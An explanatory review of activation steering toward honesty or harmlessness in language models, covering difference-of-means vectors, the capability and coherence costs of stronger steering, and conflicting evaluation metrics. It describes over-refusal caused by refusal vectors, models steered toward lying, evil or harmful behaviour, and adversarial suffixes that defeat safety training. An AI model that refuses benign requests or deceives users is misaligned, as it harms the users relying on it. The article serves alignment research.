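# Capability and coherence costs of activation steering toward honesty or harmlessness

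## What activation steering does and what it can cost

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. It edits the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word, but not the weights, the parameters learned in training. Researchers have used it to shift the topic and mood of a model's text, and to make models more honest or less willing to help with harmful requests.

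Prompting and fine-tuning can achieve many of the same effects, but steering takes little compute to prepare and is easy to adjust. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that preparing an intervention for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. Users can also raise or lower the strength of the intervention gradually by changing a single number, whereas a prompt either contains a word or doesn't. However, a high enough setting makes the model worse at other tasks, and at the extreme it writes gibberish.

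### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

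Much of the early steering work used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token at each layer. The activation at a given layer and token, written h, is the list of those 1,600 numbers.

Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an outsider can add to it too. If someone inserts a vector at layer 13, layer 14 and every layer above it compute on the altered total, and attention carries the change to later tokens. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level features, such as love versus hate, as directions in activation space, and that a given feature keeps roughly the same direction across many inputs. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary program, where adding values to roughly chosen memory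 locations would not give sensible results.

### The edit and where the vector comes from

The basic operation is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction.

The commonest recipe for v is the difference of means. Take n pairs of texts, where one member of each pair shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Run them all through the model, record the activation at the chosen layer, and subtract:

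v = (average activation on the positive texts) − (average activation on the negative texts)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the positive texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between them, (3, −1). Steering an activation of (0, 5) at α = 2 adds twice that vector, which gives (6, 3).

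For harmlessness, Panickssery and colleagues built pairs of texts from multiple-choice questions. One question asks how to plagiarize an essay without detection. Answer A suggests rewording sentences and using synonyms, while answer B declines and recommends original work or proper citation. The positive text is the question followed by "B", the negative text is the same question followed by "A", and they recorded the activation at that letter's position. Because the texts are identical before the letter, subtracting the negative activation from the positive one cancels the subject of plagiarism and should leave the difference between refusing and complying. They averaged these differences over 408 such questions.

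The two prompts in an honesty pair can differ in their instructions instead. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) give the model a role and a specific failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and then have the affected user ask about the review. The positive prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully what happened, and the negative prompt ends by telling it to deflect. The activations come from the model's own replies to the two prompts. They find the steering direction with a classifier that separates honest from dishonest activations, though they report that this direction is close to the difference of means.

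The method in this form dates from 2023. Earlier researchers had searched for each steering vector with a separate gradient descent optimization. Turner and colleagues showed that simple subtraction was enough, and that it could work with a single pair of prompts. With a vector made from "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued the words "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied related techniques to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and proposed reading and controlling such directions as a general approach to AI safety. Panickssery and colleagues then used hundreds of pairs instead of one, which averages out much of what is specific to any one prompt.

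### Truthfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids saying false things, from an honest one, which says what it represents as true. An answer can have either property without the other. If a model learned the wrong length for a river from its training data and repeats it, the answer is honest but untruthful. If the model represents one answer as correct but gives another in order to mislead, and the answer it gives happens to be right, that answer is truthful but dishonest.

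The distinction matters for steering because a false answer can have two causes. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not report it. Steering toward honesty could plausibly fix the second problem, but it can't supply a missing fact.

Researchers often steer toward one property and report the other. Zou and colleagues describe their intervention as honesty control, but they built it from the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and they scored it on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Adding their fixed vector raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 34.1%. The model may have become more honest, or it may only have become less likely to choose popular-sounding answers. The code-review scenarios of Herbster and colleagues are a cleaner test of honesty because the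 prompt contains the relevant fact, so the model can't fail through ignorance. They also count leaving the fact out as dishonest.

Harmlessness means avoiding harm, which includes declining to assist with it. Researchers usually measure refusal, which is narrower and not always a good sign, since refusing to explain how to boil an egg prevents no harm. The names of the vectors can also be confusing. Zou and colleagues extracted a direction for the harmfulness of a request. They added this "harmfulness" vector so that the model would treat requests as more dangerous and refuse more of them, which made it more harmless.

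### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Much of the evidence about damage comes as cross-entropy or perplexity, so it's worth seeing how they work. Take a piece of text and ask what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

H = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power H. Lower is better for both.

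A single very improbable token can raise perplexity more than a moderate loss of confidence on every token. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, so their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. Loosely, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. If steering halves all four probabilities, cross-entropy rises by 0.69 to 1.73 and perplexity doubles to 5.66. If steering instead leaves the first three unchanged and lowers the last to 0.001, cross-entropy rises to 2.42 and perplexity to about 11.2.

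Results also depend on which model scores which text, so numbers from one procedure can't be converted into numbers from another. Turner and colleagues had the steered model score ordinary web text. With a vector for weddings at α = 1, perplexity on wedding-related sentences fell to 0.875 of its former value, while on unrelated sentences it hardly changed (0.994). Herbster and colleagues instead had the unsteered model score text written by the steered model, which measures how natural that text is by the original model's standards.

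### Capability, coherence and usefulness

Steering can reduce a model's capability, so that it answers fewer questions correctly or reasons less well. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding their refusal vector at a multiplier of +1 lowered the average probability on the right answer from 0.63 to 0.59. Subtracting their hallucination vector, which pushes the model toward factual answers, lowered it to 0.57. They judge the overall effect on MMLU not significant, but they had cut every question to two options, so guessing alone scores 0.5. The refusal vector therefore removed nearly a third of the unsteered model's 0.13 margin over guessing.

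Loss of coherence is easier to see. When Turner and colleagues raised the coefficient on a wedding vector to +100 (they normally stayed below 15), GPT-2-XL produced "I don't know what i n the being of it". Milder cases include repetition, drifting sentences and broken grammar. Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell at larger multipliers, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, so they capped the multipliers.

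Steering can make a model less useful without making its prose worse. With the refusal vector added, Llama 2 7B Chat responded to a question about its favourite planet by explaining that an AI assistant has no preferences, then offered a fact about Earth. The response would still score well on fluency. Zou and colleagues measured a more serious loss of usefulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. On plain requests, the unsteered model followed 94% of the benign instructions and refused 99% of the harmful ones. With the harmfulness vector added, it followed 86% of the benign ones and still refused 99% of the harmful ones, so steering made it less helpful without making it refuse more harmful requests. Measuring perplexity would not have revealed this loss, because polite refusals are highly predictable text.

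### Why one paper's α is not another's

Values of α usually can't be compared directly across papers, because α multiplies a vector and the vectors have different lengths. Steering at α = 10 in one paper may not be ten times as strong as steering at α = 1 in another.

| Method | What the coefficient means | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Multiplies the raw difference between two prompts | The first tokens of the prompt |
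| Panickssery and colleagues | Multiplies a mean difference, with lengths equalized across behaviours but not across layers | Every token after the user's prompt |
| Herbster and colleagues, uniform method | At 1, adds the gap between the average honest and dishonest activations along v | All tokens, or generated tokens only |
| Herbster and colleagues, target method | Counts standard deviations beyond the honest average | Only tokens that a test marks as misaligned |
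| Herbster and colleagues, mirror method | At 1, reflects the activation fully across the boundary between honest and dishonest | Only tokens that a test marks as misaligned |

α has three meanings even within the paper by Herbster and colleagues. In their target method, setting α = 0 still moves the marked tokens to the honest average, so it does not turn steering off.

A worked case shows what would be comparable. Let the activation have a norm (its length as a vector) of 100, let the steering vector have a norm of 10, and let α be 4. The edit adds a vector of norm 40, which is 40% of the activation. A group that first scales its vector to length one would describe the identical edit as α = 40. A group that measures in gaps between classes, with a gap of 20, would call it α = 2. The quantity that stays put through all of this is the ratio

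r = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

which is 0.4 however anyone chooses to write α. Papers would be much easier to compare if they all reported it.

Turner and colleagues computed this ratio for their own vectors. At layer 20 with a coefficient of +10, their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked well and was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. By their estimate, about 90% of the residual stream at those positions then came from the steering vector. GPT-2-XL still wrote grammatical, abusive English. But the edit touched only a couple of positions at the front of the prompt, and the model could still process the remaining tokens undisturbed, so the experiment doesn't show that a ratio of 10 is safe for a method that steers every token.

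The ratio r also depends on the layer. Residual stream norms grow roughly exponentially with depth, as Panickssery and colleagues note, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller push relative to the activation in later layers. The ratio also does not measure direction. A 40% shift at right angles to the activation turns it by about 22 degrees, while a 40% shift in the activation's own direction only makes it longer. The ratio therefore gives a common scale for comparing the size of pushes, but alone it is a poor predictor of the harm they do.

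### Is there a usable range?

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering too weakly fails to produce the behaviour, while steering too strongly degrades the model beyond repair. Their analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that a "sweet spot" lies in between. The main question is whether real models have a range of strengths that substantially changes values like honesty and harmlessness without degrading the model.

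Herbster and colleagues offer a standard for judging both honesty and coherence under steering. They give a model a malicious system prompt, steer it, and check whether its honesty score returns to near its level under a well-meaning prompt while its coherence stays at or above 90% of its level under that prompt. The 90% threshold is a choice, and someone deploying a model to the public might want a stricter one. A coherence threshold also isn't enough by itself, because a model could write excellent prose while failing exams or refusing reasonable requests, so Herbster and colleagues test capabilities separately.

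Whether steering is worthwhile also depends on how much safety there is to gain. On plain requests, the harmfulness vector of Zou and colleagues added no safety and lowered helpfulness by 8 points, because Vicuna already refused nearly everything it should. When they attached an adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that defeats a model's safety training, the unsteered model refused only 16% of harmful requests. Steering raised that to 81% and lowered the share of benign requests followed from 98% to 92%, a trade most people would accept.

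## Why stronger steering damages the output

There are two main explanations for the damage. The first is that steering makes some words more likely, as intended, but those words often don't fit the text. The second is that steering produces activations that didn't occur in training, which the model's later layers can't process properly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues developed the first explanation into a mathematical theory that predicts how fast the damage grows with α.

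### A model simple enough to solve

A full transformer is too complicated to solve exactly, so the analysis uses a much simpler model with no attention and no stack of layers. This model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector h. Multiplying h by a matrix produces a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The analysis assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. This is realistic for such a small model, since one reached a cross-entropy of about 1.3318 in training, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

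The training data is simplified too. The vocabulary is split into separate groups of tokens, each representing one concept. Every context contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely after contexts from its own group. For example, a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. The assumption that they do probably fits refusal better than honesty, because refusals have typical words such as "sorry" and "cannot", while true and false sentences can use the same words.

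Steering adds αv to h, where v is the difference of means. Since the only remaining step before the softmax is a multiplication, this adds α × M(z) to the logit of each token z, where

M(z) = (average of ln p(z) over the positive contexts) − (average of ln p(z) over the negative contexts)

They call M(z) the log-odds of the token. A token with M = 1 is typically about 2.7 times as likely after the positive contexts as after the negative ones. M depends on the texts that went into the steering vector, and doesn't depend on the prompt the model is answering. The steered probability of each token is then

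p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) × exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### A worked example

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The meeting was": "great" with probability 0.5, "long" with 0.3 and "awful" with 0.2. A steering vector for joy gives them log-odds of 1, 0 and −1. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which gives 1.36, 0.30 and 0.07. Dividing by their sum, 1.73, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04.

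To find the cost, assume that real text still continues in the original proportions. The average of M under those proportions is 0.3, and the cross-entropy rises by

ln(Σ p × exp(αM)) − 0.3α

| α | Probability of "great" | Rise in cross-entropy | Rise by the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.22 |

The first unit of steering strength raises the probability of "great" by 28 percentage points and the damage to the output by 0.25. The second unit raises the probability by about half as much and the damage by about twice as much.

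### Why most tokens rise and then fall

A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the steered probabilities. But increasing α also raises that average, so every token except those with the highest M eventually falls below it and starts to lose probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this rise and fall a bump.

For another prompt, "The wait was", the unsteered probabilities are 0.1 for "great", 0.3 for "long" and 0.6 for "awful". With the same vector, the probability of "long" rises from 0.30 to 0.38 at α ≈ 0.9, then drops to 0.27 at α = 2. After "The meeting was", the probability of "long" falls as soon as α rises above zero. The peak depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too much for another.

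They also prove that tokens from the target concept reach their peak probability at higher steering strengths than other tokens do. As steering gets stronger, the concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the concept takes over, but the variety of words within the concept shrinks. A model steered toward joy would at first use many joyful words, and at extreme strengths only the one or two with the highest M. The best strength they propose is below the point where this variety collapses, when the model already favours the concept but still has many words to choose from.

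### Why the cost grows with the square of α

For small α, they prove that

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The variance is taken over the tokens the model was likely to produce in each context, then averaged over contexts. It measures how unevenly the vector affects those tokens. In the worked example, M² averages 0.7 and M averages 0.3, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.3² = 0.61 and the rule gives 0.305α².

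The rule is accurate only when α is near zero. It overstates the damage by 22% at α = 1 and by 54% at α = 2, because the variance shrinks as probability shifts to "great", falling from 0.61 to 0.09 by α = 2.

The formula also suggests that there is a usable range of steering strengths, because for small α the benefit grows in proportion to α, while the damage grows with α², which is much smaller. At α = 0.1, the probability of "great" rises by 3.5 percentage points and cross-entropy rises by only 0.003. Weak steering therefore does little damage in this model, though it may be too weak to turn a dishonest answer into an honest one.

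Earlier experiments had already provided evidence for the same law. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered four 7-billion-parameter models toward concepts such as truthfulness and humour, and measured perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy, grew roughly with α². They used this fit in a score that weighs how much more strongly the output shows a concept against the rise in perplexity.

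The theorem can't fully explain their result. They fitted the curve to perplexities as high as 2,000 (a cross-entropy of 7.6), far outside the region where the theorem applies. Their edits also acted on at least eight layers at once and rescaled each activation to its original length, whereas the theory assumes plain addition. They left out the points above 2,000, which were from the steering strengths where the curve was most likely to level off.

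### Very large strengths and the loss of the prompt

In the simplified model, cross-entropy rises without limit as α increases, and in the worked example it eventually grows by 0.7 for each extra unit of α. Real transformers behave differently because they rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or feedforward step, and again before the final conversion to probabilities. This normalisation mostly preserves the vector's direction and discards its length.

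Because the later layers only read normalised vectors, the amount they add to the residual stream stays bounded however large α becomes. The steering term αv grows with α until it outweighs everything else in the stream, and after the final normalisation only the direction of v is left.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and ignore what later layers add. One prompt produces the activation (0, 5), another produces (5, 0), and the steering vector v is (3, −1). Scaled to length one, the two activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are perpendicular. Adding αv with α = 2 and rescaling gives (0.89, 0.45) and (0.98, −0.18), which still differ. With α = 100, the results are (0.95, −0.30) and (0.95, −0.31), which leave the model little information to distinguish the two prompts.

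Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering gets stronger, the output of a real transformer approaches a limit where the same few tokens dominate whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising, because stronger steering barely changes the output any further. The proof assumes that the steering vector is present at every token position, so it doesn't cover edits to only the start of the prompt, such as the "Anger" minus "Calm" edit by Turner and colleagues.

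### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and sycophancy, but not honesty or refusal. To measure the damage, they steered each model and computed its cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0, rose as steering grew stronger in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths.

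The predictions about individual tokens also matched the results well for middle and late layers. At α = 200, steering toward joy gave high probability to words such as "happiness" and "laughter". For lying, the top words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". This much looser match is consistent with the suspicion that honesty has no distinctive vocabulary.

The S-shaped rise of the concept was less reliable. Another language model judged whether the concept was present in sampled responses, and the curves were cleaner for joy than for lying. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil produced an early rise followed by a dip, because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The judge's instructions also accepted a single related word as enough, even in text that made no sense. A high score on these curves can therefore mean that the model writes evil-sounding gibberish, so it shouldn't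 count as evidence of successful control.

### Does steering always make a model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This holds in their simplified model. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to steering strength α equals the average of M under the steered model minus its average in the data. A perfectly trained model matches the data, so the slope at α = 0 is zero. Such a model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on that data, and any change to its probabilities raises it.

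A chat model may not be at that minimum. After it learns to predict web text, post-training adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers people like. Suppose this made the model too cheerful for web text, so that after "The meeting was" it gives "great", "long" and "awful" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the true proportions are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Steering it at α = −0.5 lowers cross-entropy by about 0.09, but it does so by undoing part of the post-training, so the model could predict web text better and be a worse assistant.

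They also report the U shape for instruction-tuned models, so any slope at zero must be small compared with the damage at large strengths. But the curve would still look like a U over a wide range of strengths if its lowest point were slightly to one side of zero. There is strong evidence that large strengths raise cross-entropy on web text, but weaker evidence that every nonzero strength does.

The theorem's claim is global, so steering can still improve predictions on a selected set of text. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings, because choosing those sentences means choosing cases where wedding words come next. Similarly, in the worked example, steering toward joy would improve the model's predictions if someone tested it only on meetings that people called great.

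Cross-entropy can rise without making the model's answers worse, and even a small rise can come with a serious error. After "The meeting was", steering at α = 2 raises cross-entropy by 0.79, but "great" remains the most likely token, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer. After "The wait was", steering at α ≈ 0.7 raises cross-entropy by only 0.12, but from that strength onward "awful" is no longer the most likely token, so the same model gets the answer wrong if "awful" was correct.

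Evidence from real models is mixed. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a model toward evil, its MMLU score fell as α increased, as cross-entropy would suggest. However, *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward various personality traits and found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict the loss of coherence. A model could therefore do well on conventional benchmarks and still write incoherently.

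Stronger steering probably damages the output partly because errors accumulate as the model writes. When researchers measure cross-entropy on existing text, they give the model the correct preceding words at every step. When the model generates a response, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. If steering adds a 1% chance of a bad token at each step, and the steps are independent, about 95% of 300-token responses will contain at least one.

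### The out-of-distribution explanation

The second explanation is that a large steering vector pushes activations outside the range that the layers after the edit were trained on. During training, those layers receive only activations that real text produces, which may occupy a small part of the space of possible activations. Von Rütte and colleagues attribute the "gibberish" they saw under strong steering to this shift, but they didn't measure it.

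Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, developed the idea into a formula. They assume that normal activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers become less reliable as activations move away from it. They then write reliability as

D = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, and L and p set how quickly reliability falls. Positive and negative steering each have their own three constants.

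The test of the formula used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of their probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. Their total probability measures utility, or how well the model still produces any sensible answer. The test covered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B chat models, steered on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Preference rose in a straight line at low steering strengths and then flattened, while utility peaked near zero and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The formula fitted closely, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings.

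The fit is weaker evidence for the manifold explanation than it sounds, because the utility formula has eight adjustable constants and can fit many smooth curves with a peak in the middle. Xu and colleagues also did not measure the manifold or any activation's distance from it. The damage does have the shape their explanation predicts, but the log-odds theory predicts much the same one. D also falls near its peak with the square of the distance from it, and levels off at large strengths.

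*Steering at the Source* found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Either explanation could account for this asymmetry. Activations for extreme traits may well lie further from normal ones, but the log-odds formula can also produce asymmetry. In the worked example, the damage is 0.33 when steering against joy at α = −1 and 0.25 when steering toward it at α = 1, because the model already favoured "great". Post-training has already moved chat models toward honesty and harmlessness, so steering them further that way may likewise do less damage than steering them toward evil.

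If malfunctioning later layers caused all the damage, steering at the end of the model should do very little damage, because almost nothing comes after the edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the U shape for early, middle and late layers alike, so at least some of the damage doesn't depend on later layers malfunctioning. However, the tokens that came to dominate generally had extreme log-odds only with steering at the final layer. When an intermediate layer is steered, the layers after it must therefore change the edit's effect. Those layers might be malfunctioning, or they might be processing the edit normally in a way the simple theory leaves out.

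A direct test would compare two edits that change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, only one of which keeps the activations close to normal. Better text from that edit would support the out-of-distribution explanation. Neither paper includes this test. I suspect both mechanisms operate, with the log-odds effect present at every strength and the out-of-distribution effect becoming important at larger ones.

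How much of the damage is avoidable depends on its cause. Changing a model's word probabilities always moves them away from the data, so no method can completely remove the damage from shifting log-odds. But an edit that preserves the length of the activations, for example, might achieve the same change in behaviour with less damage from unfamiliar activations.

### How the output fails as strength increases

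The theory suggests that output fails in stages, with the model first drifting away from the request and toward the concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steered models often stopped following the prompt and switched entirely to the steered behaviour. Across all its trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

As steering strength increases, probability concentrates on fewer tokens and the text becomes repetitive. The repeated tokens may be unrelated to the concept. In some experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, hyphens or full stops became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated into punctuation. At extreme strengths, the prompt no longer affects the output.

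The whole sequence can occur within a small range of α. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful behaviour by adding vectors at its first sixteen layers, and tested it on 313 harmful requests. At α = 1, every response scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence, but only one met the paper's criterion for misaligned behaviour. At α = 3, only 63 responses, about a fifth, passed the coherence threshold, and at α = 5 only four did. Some responses stayed coherent at α = 3 while others did not, which fits the prediction that the breaking point differs between prompts.

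Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. A researcher first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens receive most of the probability or the prompt no longer affects the output, and rules out everything above it. From the remaining range, they pick the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. This still requires a search, and the result depends on how well the measure used to set the limit reflects output quality.

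## How the damage is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers measure the damage from steering in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same model at the same steering strength. The tests differ in how much text the model has to write, how researchers score it, and how strongly they steer. These differences explain most of the apparent conflict in the evidence.

### Perplexity and repetition

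Measuring a steered model's perplexity on fixed text takes little compute, needs no judge, and detects losses of confidence too small to change any answer. Von Rütte and colleagues measured it on conversations that human raters had marked as high quality. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 100 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

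The choice of test passages matters because some of the rise in perplexity may be intended. A model steered away from toxic language should assign lower probability to toxic comments, so a test on unfiltered web text would count part of the intended change as damage. Testing on high-quality conversations avoids much of this problem. But a test on fixed passages can't measure how mistakes accumulate as the model writes.

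The alternative is to let the steered model write and have the unsteered model score the result, as *Steering at the Source* does. The score then reflects mistakes that accumulate as the model writes, but any predictable text scores well, including loops. If a steered model writes "like" over and over, the unsteered model may soon give each further "like" a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A good sentence with a probability of 0.3 per token would have a perplexity of about 3.3, which is three times worse.

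Perplexity can penalise successful steering. If steering makes a serious model funny, the original model will assign its jokes a low probability, even when they are good. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether steering amplified a trait or suppressed it, although coherence collapsed much sooner under amplification. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity followed the loss of coherence more closely, but not exactly.

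Researchers can easily measure loops by counting how many pairs of consecutive words in a response are repeats. "I can help you. I can help you. I can help you." has eleven pairs but only four different ones, so seven are repeats. Counting longer sequences gives fewer false alarms. Researchers can also count whole sentences that recur in responses to different prompts, which would reveal a model that gives every user the same refusal. Neither count needs a judge, but neither detects fluent nonsense, and lists, poems and code contain repetition for good reasons.

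### Multiple-choice exams

Researchers usually report accuracy on MMLU, but some report the average probability on the right answer, and steering can change the two by very different amounts. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question, and steering lowers this to 0.6, the average probability falls by 0.3 but accuracy stays at 100%. If steering instead lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the average falls by only 0.02 but accuracy drops from 100% to zero.

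Drops in accuracy are also hard to compare across tests because guessing earns different scores. Random guessing scores about 50% with two options, 25% with four, and 10% with the ten options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning. A fall from 63% to 57% on a two-option test therefore removes nearly half of the margin over guessing, while a fall from 83% to 77% on a four-option test removes about a tenth. A score well below the guessing rate usually means the model failed to answer in the expected form.

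The main weakness of these exams is that the model writes almost nothing. A one-letter answer can show that the model still has the knowledge, but not whether it could explain that answer in a paragraph.

### Judging whole responses

Other tests have the model write full responses, which another language model judges. MT-Bench contains 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval uses about 800 everyday instructions and reports a win rate, which is how often the judge picks the model's response over a reference model's. Both tests measure usefulness as well as fluency, so they can reveal needless refusals and off-topic answers. MT-Bench scores have fallen under harmlessness steering. But an overall score doesn't show why a response was worse, and judges tend to rate longer responses higher.

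Coherence scores are narrower. In *Steering at the Source*, GPT-4.1-mini rates each response from 0 to 100, where 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and shows no hallucination or confusion. The judge is also instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct, which is inconsistent with penalizing hallucination, since an invented fact is a hallucination. A fluent lie can therefore score 100, so researchers have to measure honesty separately.

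Three human readers compared pairs of responses and agreed with the judge about which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. However, every pair contained one response scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30. This shows that the judge can distinguish good text from ruined text, but it doesn't show whether a response scoring 90 is reliably better than one scoring 80. Standards such as the 90% coherence threshold of Herbster and colleagues depend on differences of about that size.

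One set of sample responses shows how both the coherence score and the trait score behave as steering gets stronger. The researchers instructed Qwen2.5-7B to be funny, asked it how to recycle household items, and then added a humour vector:

| α | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |

The judge probably deducted some coherence points for jokes even before steering, since the unsteered response was readable and on topic. The first unit of steering raised the humour score by 3 points and lowered the coherence score by 33. At α = 2, much of the response was the word "like", yet the judge still gave it 69 for humour. These are single responses, so the exact scores mean little, but they show that a judge can give gibberish a high score for the trait.

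The same researchers used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Coherence collapsed at smaller steering strengths than those at which IFEval scores fell modestly. The fall was probably modest because rambling text can still be long enough and contain the keyword.

### Combining effect and damage in one score

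A method can look harmless because it hardly changes the model, so researchers often combine the effect and the damage in a single number. The perplexity-normalised effect size of von Rütte and colleagues starts from a ratio:

PNE(α) = [p(α) − p(0)] / [PPL(α) / PPL(0)]

Here p(α) is the proportion of responses that show the concept at strength α, and PPL is perplexity on the fixed conversations. The final score is the highest value of this ratio over all strengths minus the lowest. A single noisy point can distort a maximum, so the paper also estimates it from smooth curves, using an S-shaped function for the effect and its α² fit for perplexity.

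Suppose an unsteered model answers truthfully 50% of the time and has a perplexity of 5.

| α | Truthful answers | Perplexity | PNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 6 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 70% | 6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 80% | 10 | 0.15 |

The ratio favours α = 1 over α = 2, because the extra truthful answers don't make up for the higher perplexity. The final score is 0.17 − (−0.25) = 0.42, and more than half of it comes from making the model less truthful. A high score therefore shows that a vector controls truthfulness, but the vector may lower it more than it raises it. The penalty is also arguably lenient, since doubling the perplexity only halves the credit.

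In the experiments, the best truthfulness setting scored 0.43. It moved a Mistral 7B model between 22% and 78% truthful answers while perplexity stayed below 10. Compliance with requests scored 1.00, the highest of any concept, using a vector meant to make the model behave appropriately. But the vector made the model comply more or refuse more regardless of what the user asked, so it did not improve the model's judgement. The formula can't penalise this, because neither the compliance rate nor perplexity on fixed text depends on whether a refusal was justified.

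Soo and colleagues multiply a behaviour score by a coherence score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 for behaviour and 0.5 for coherence gets 0.5 overall, the same as a response with those scores reversed, even though the first might be unreadable and the second is a normal response with a weaker effect.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use a stricter combination in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models. A judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

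score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give zero, where an ordinary average would give 1.33, so a response can't compensate for gibberish by showing the concept strongly. Prompting scored highest on this measure, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-of-means steering trailed both. The concepts were mostly specific topics, so the result doesn't settle whether a prompt would beat a vector for honesty, especially when an attacker controls part of the prompt.

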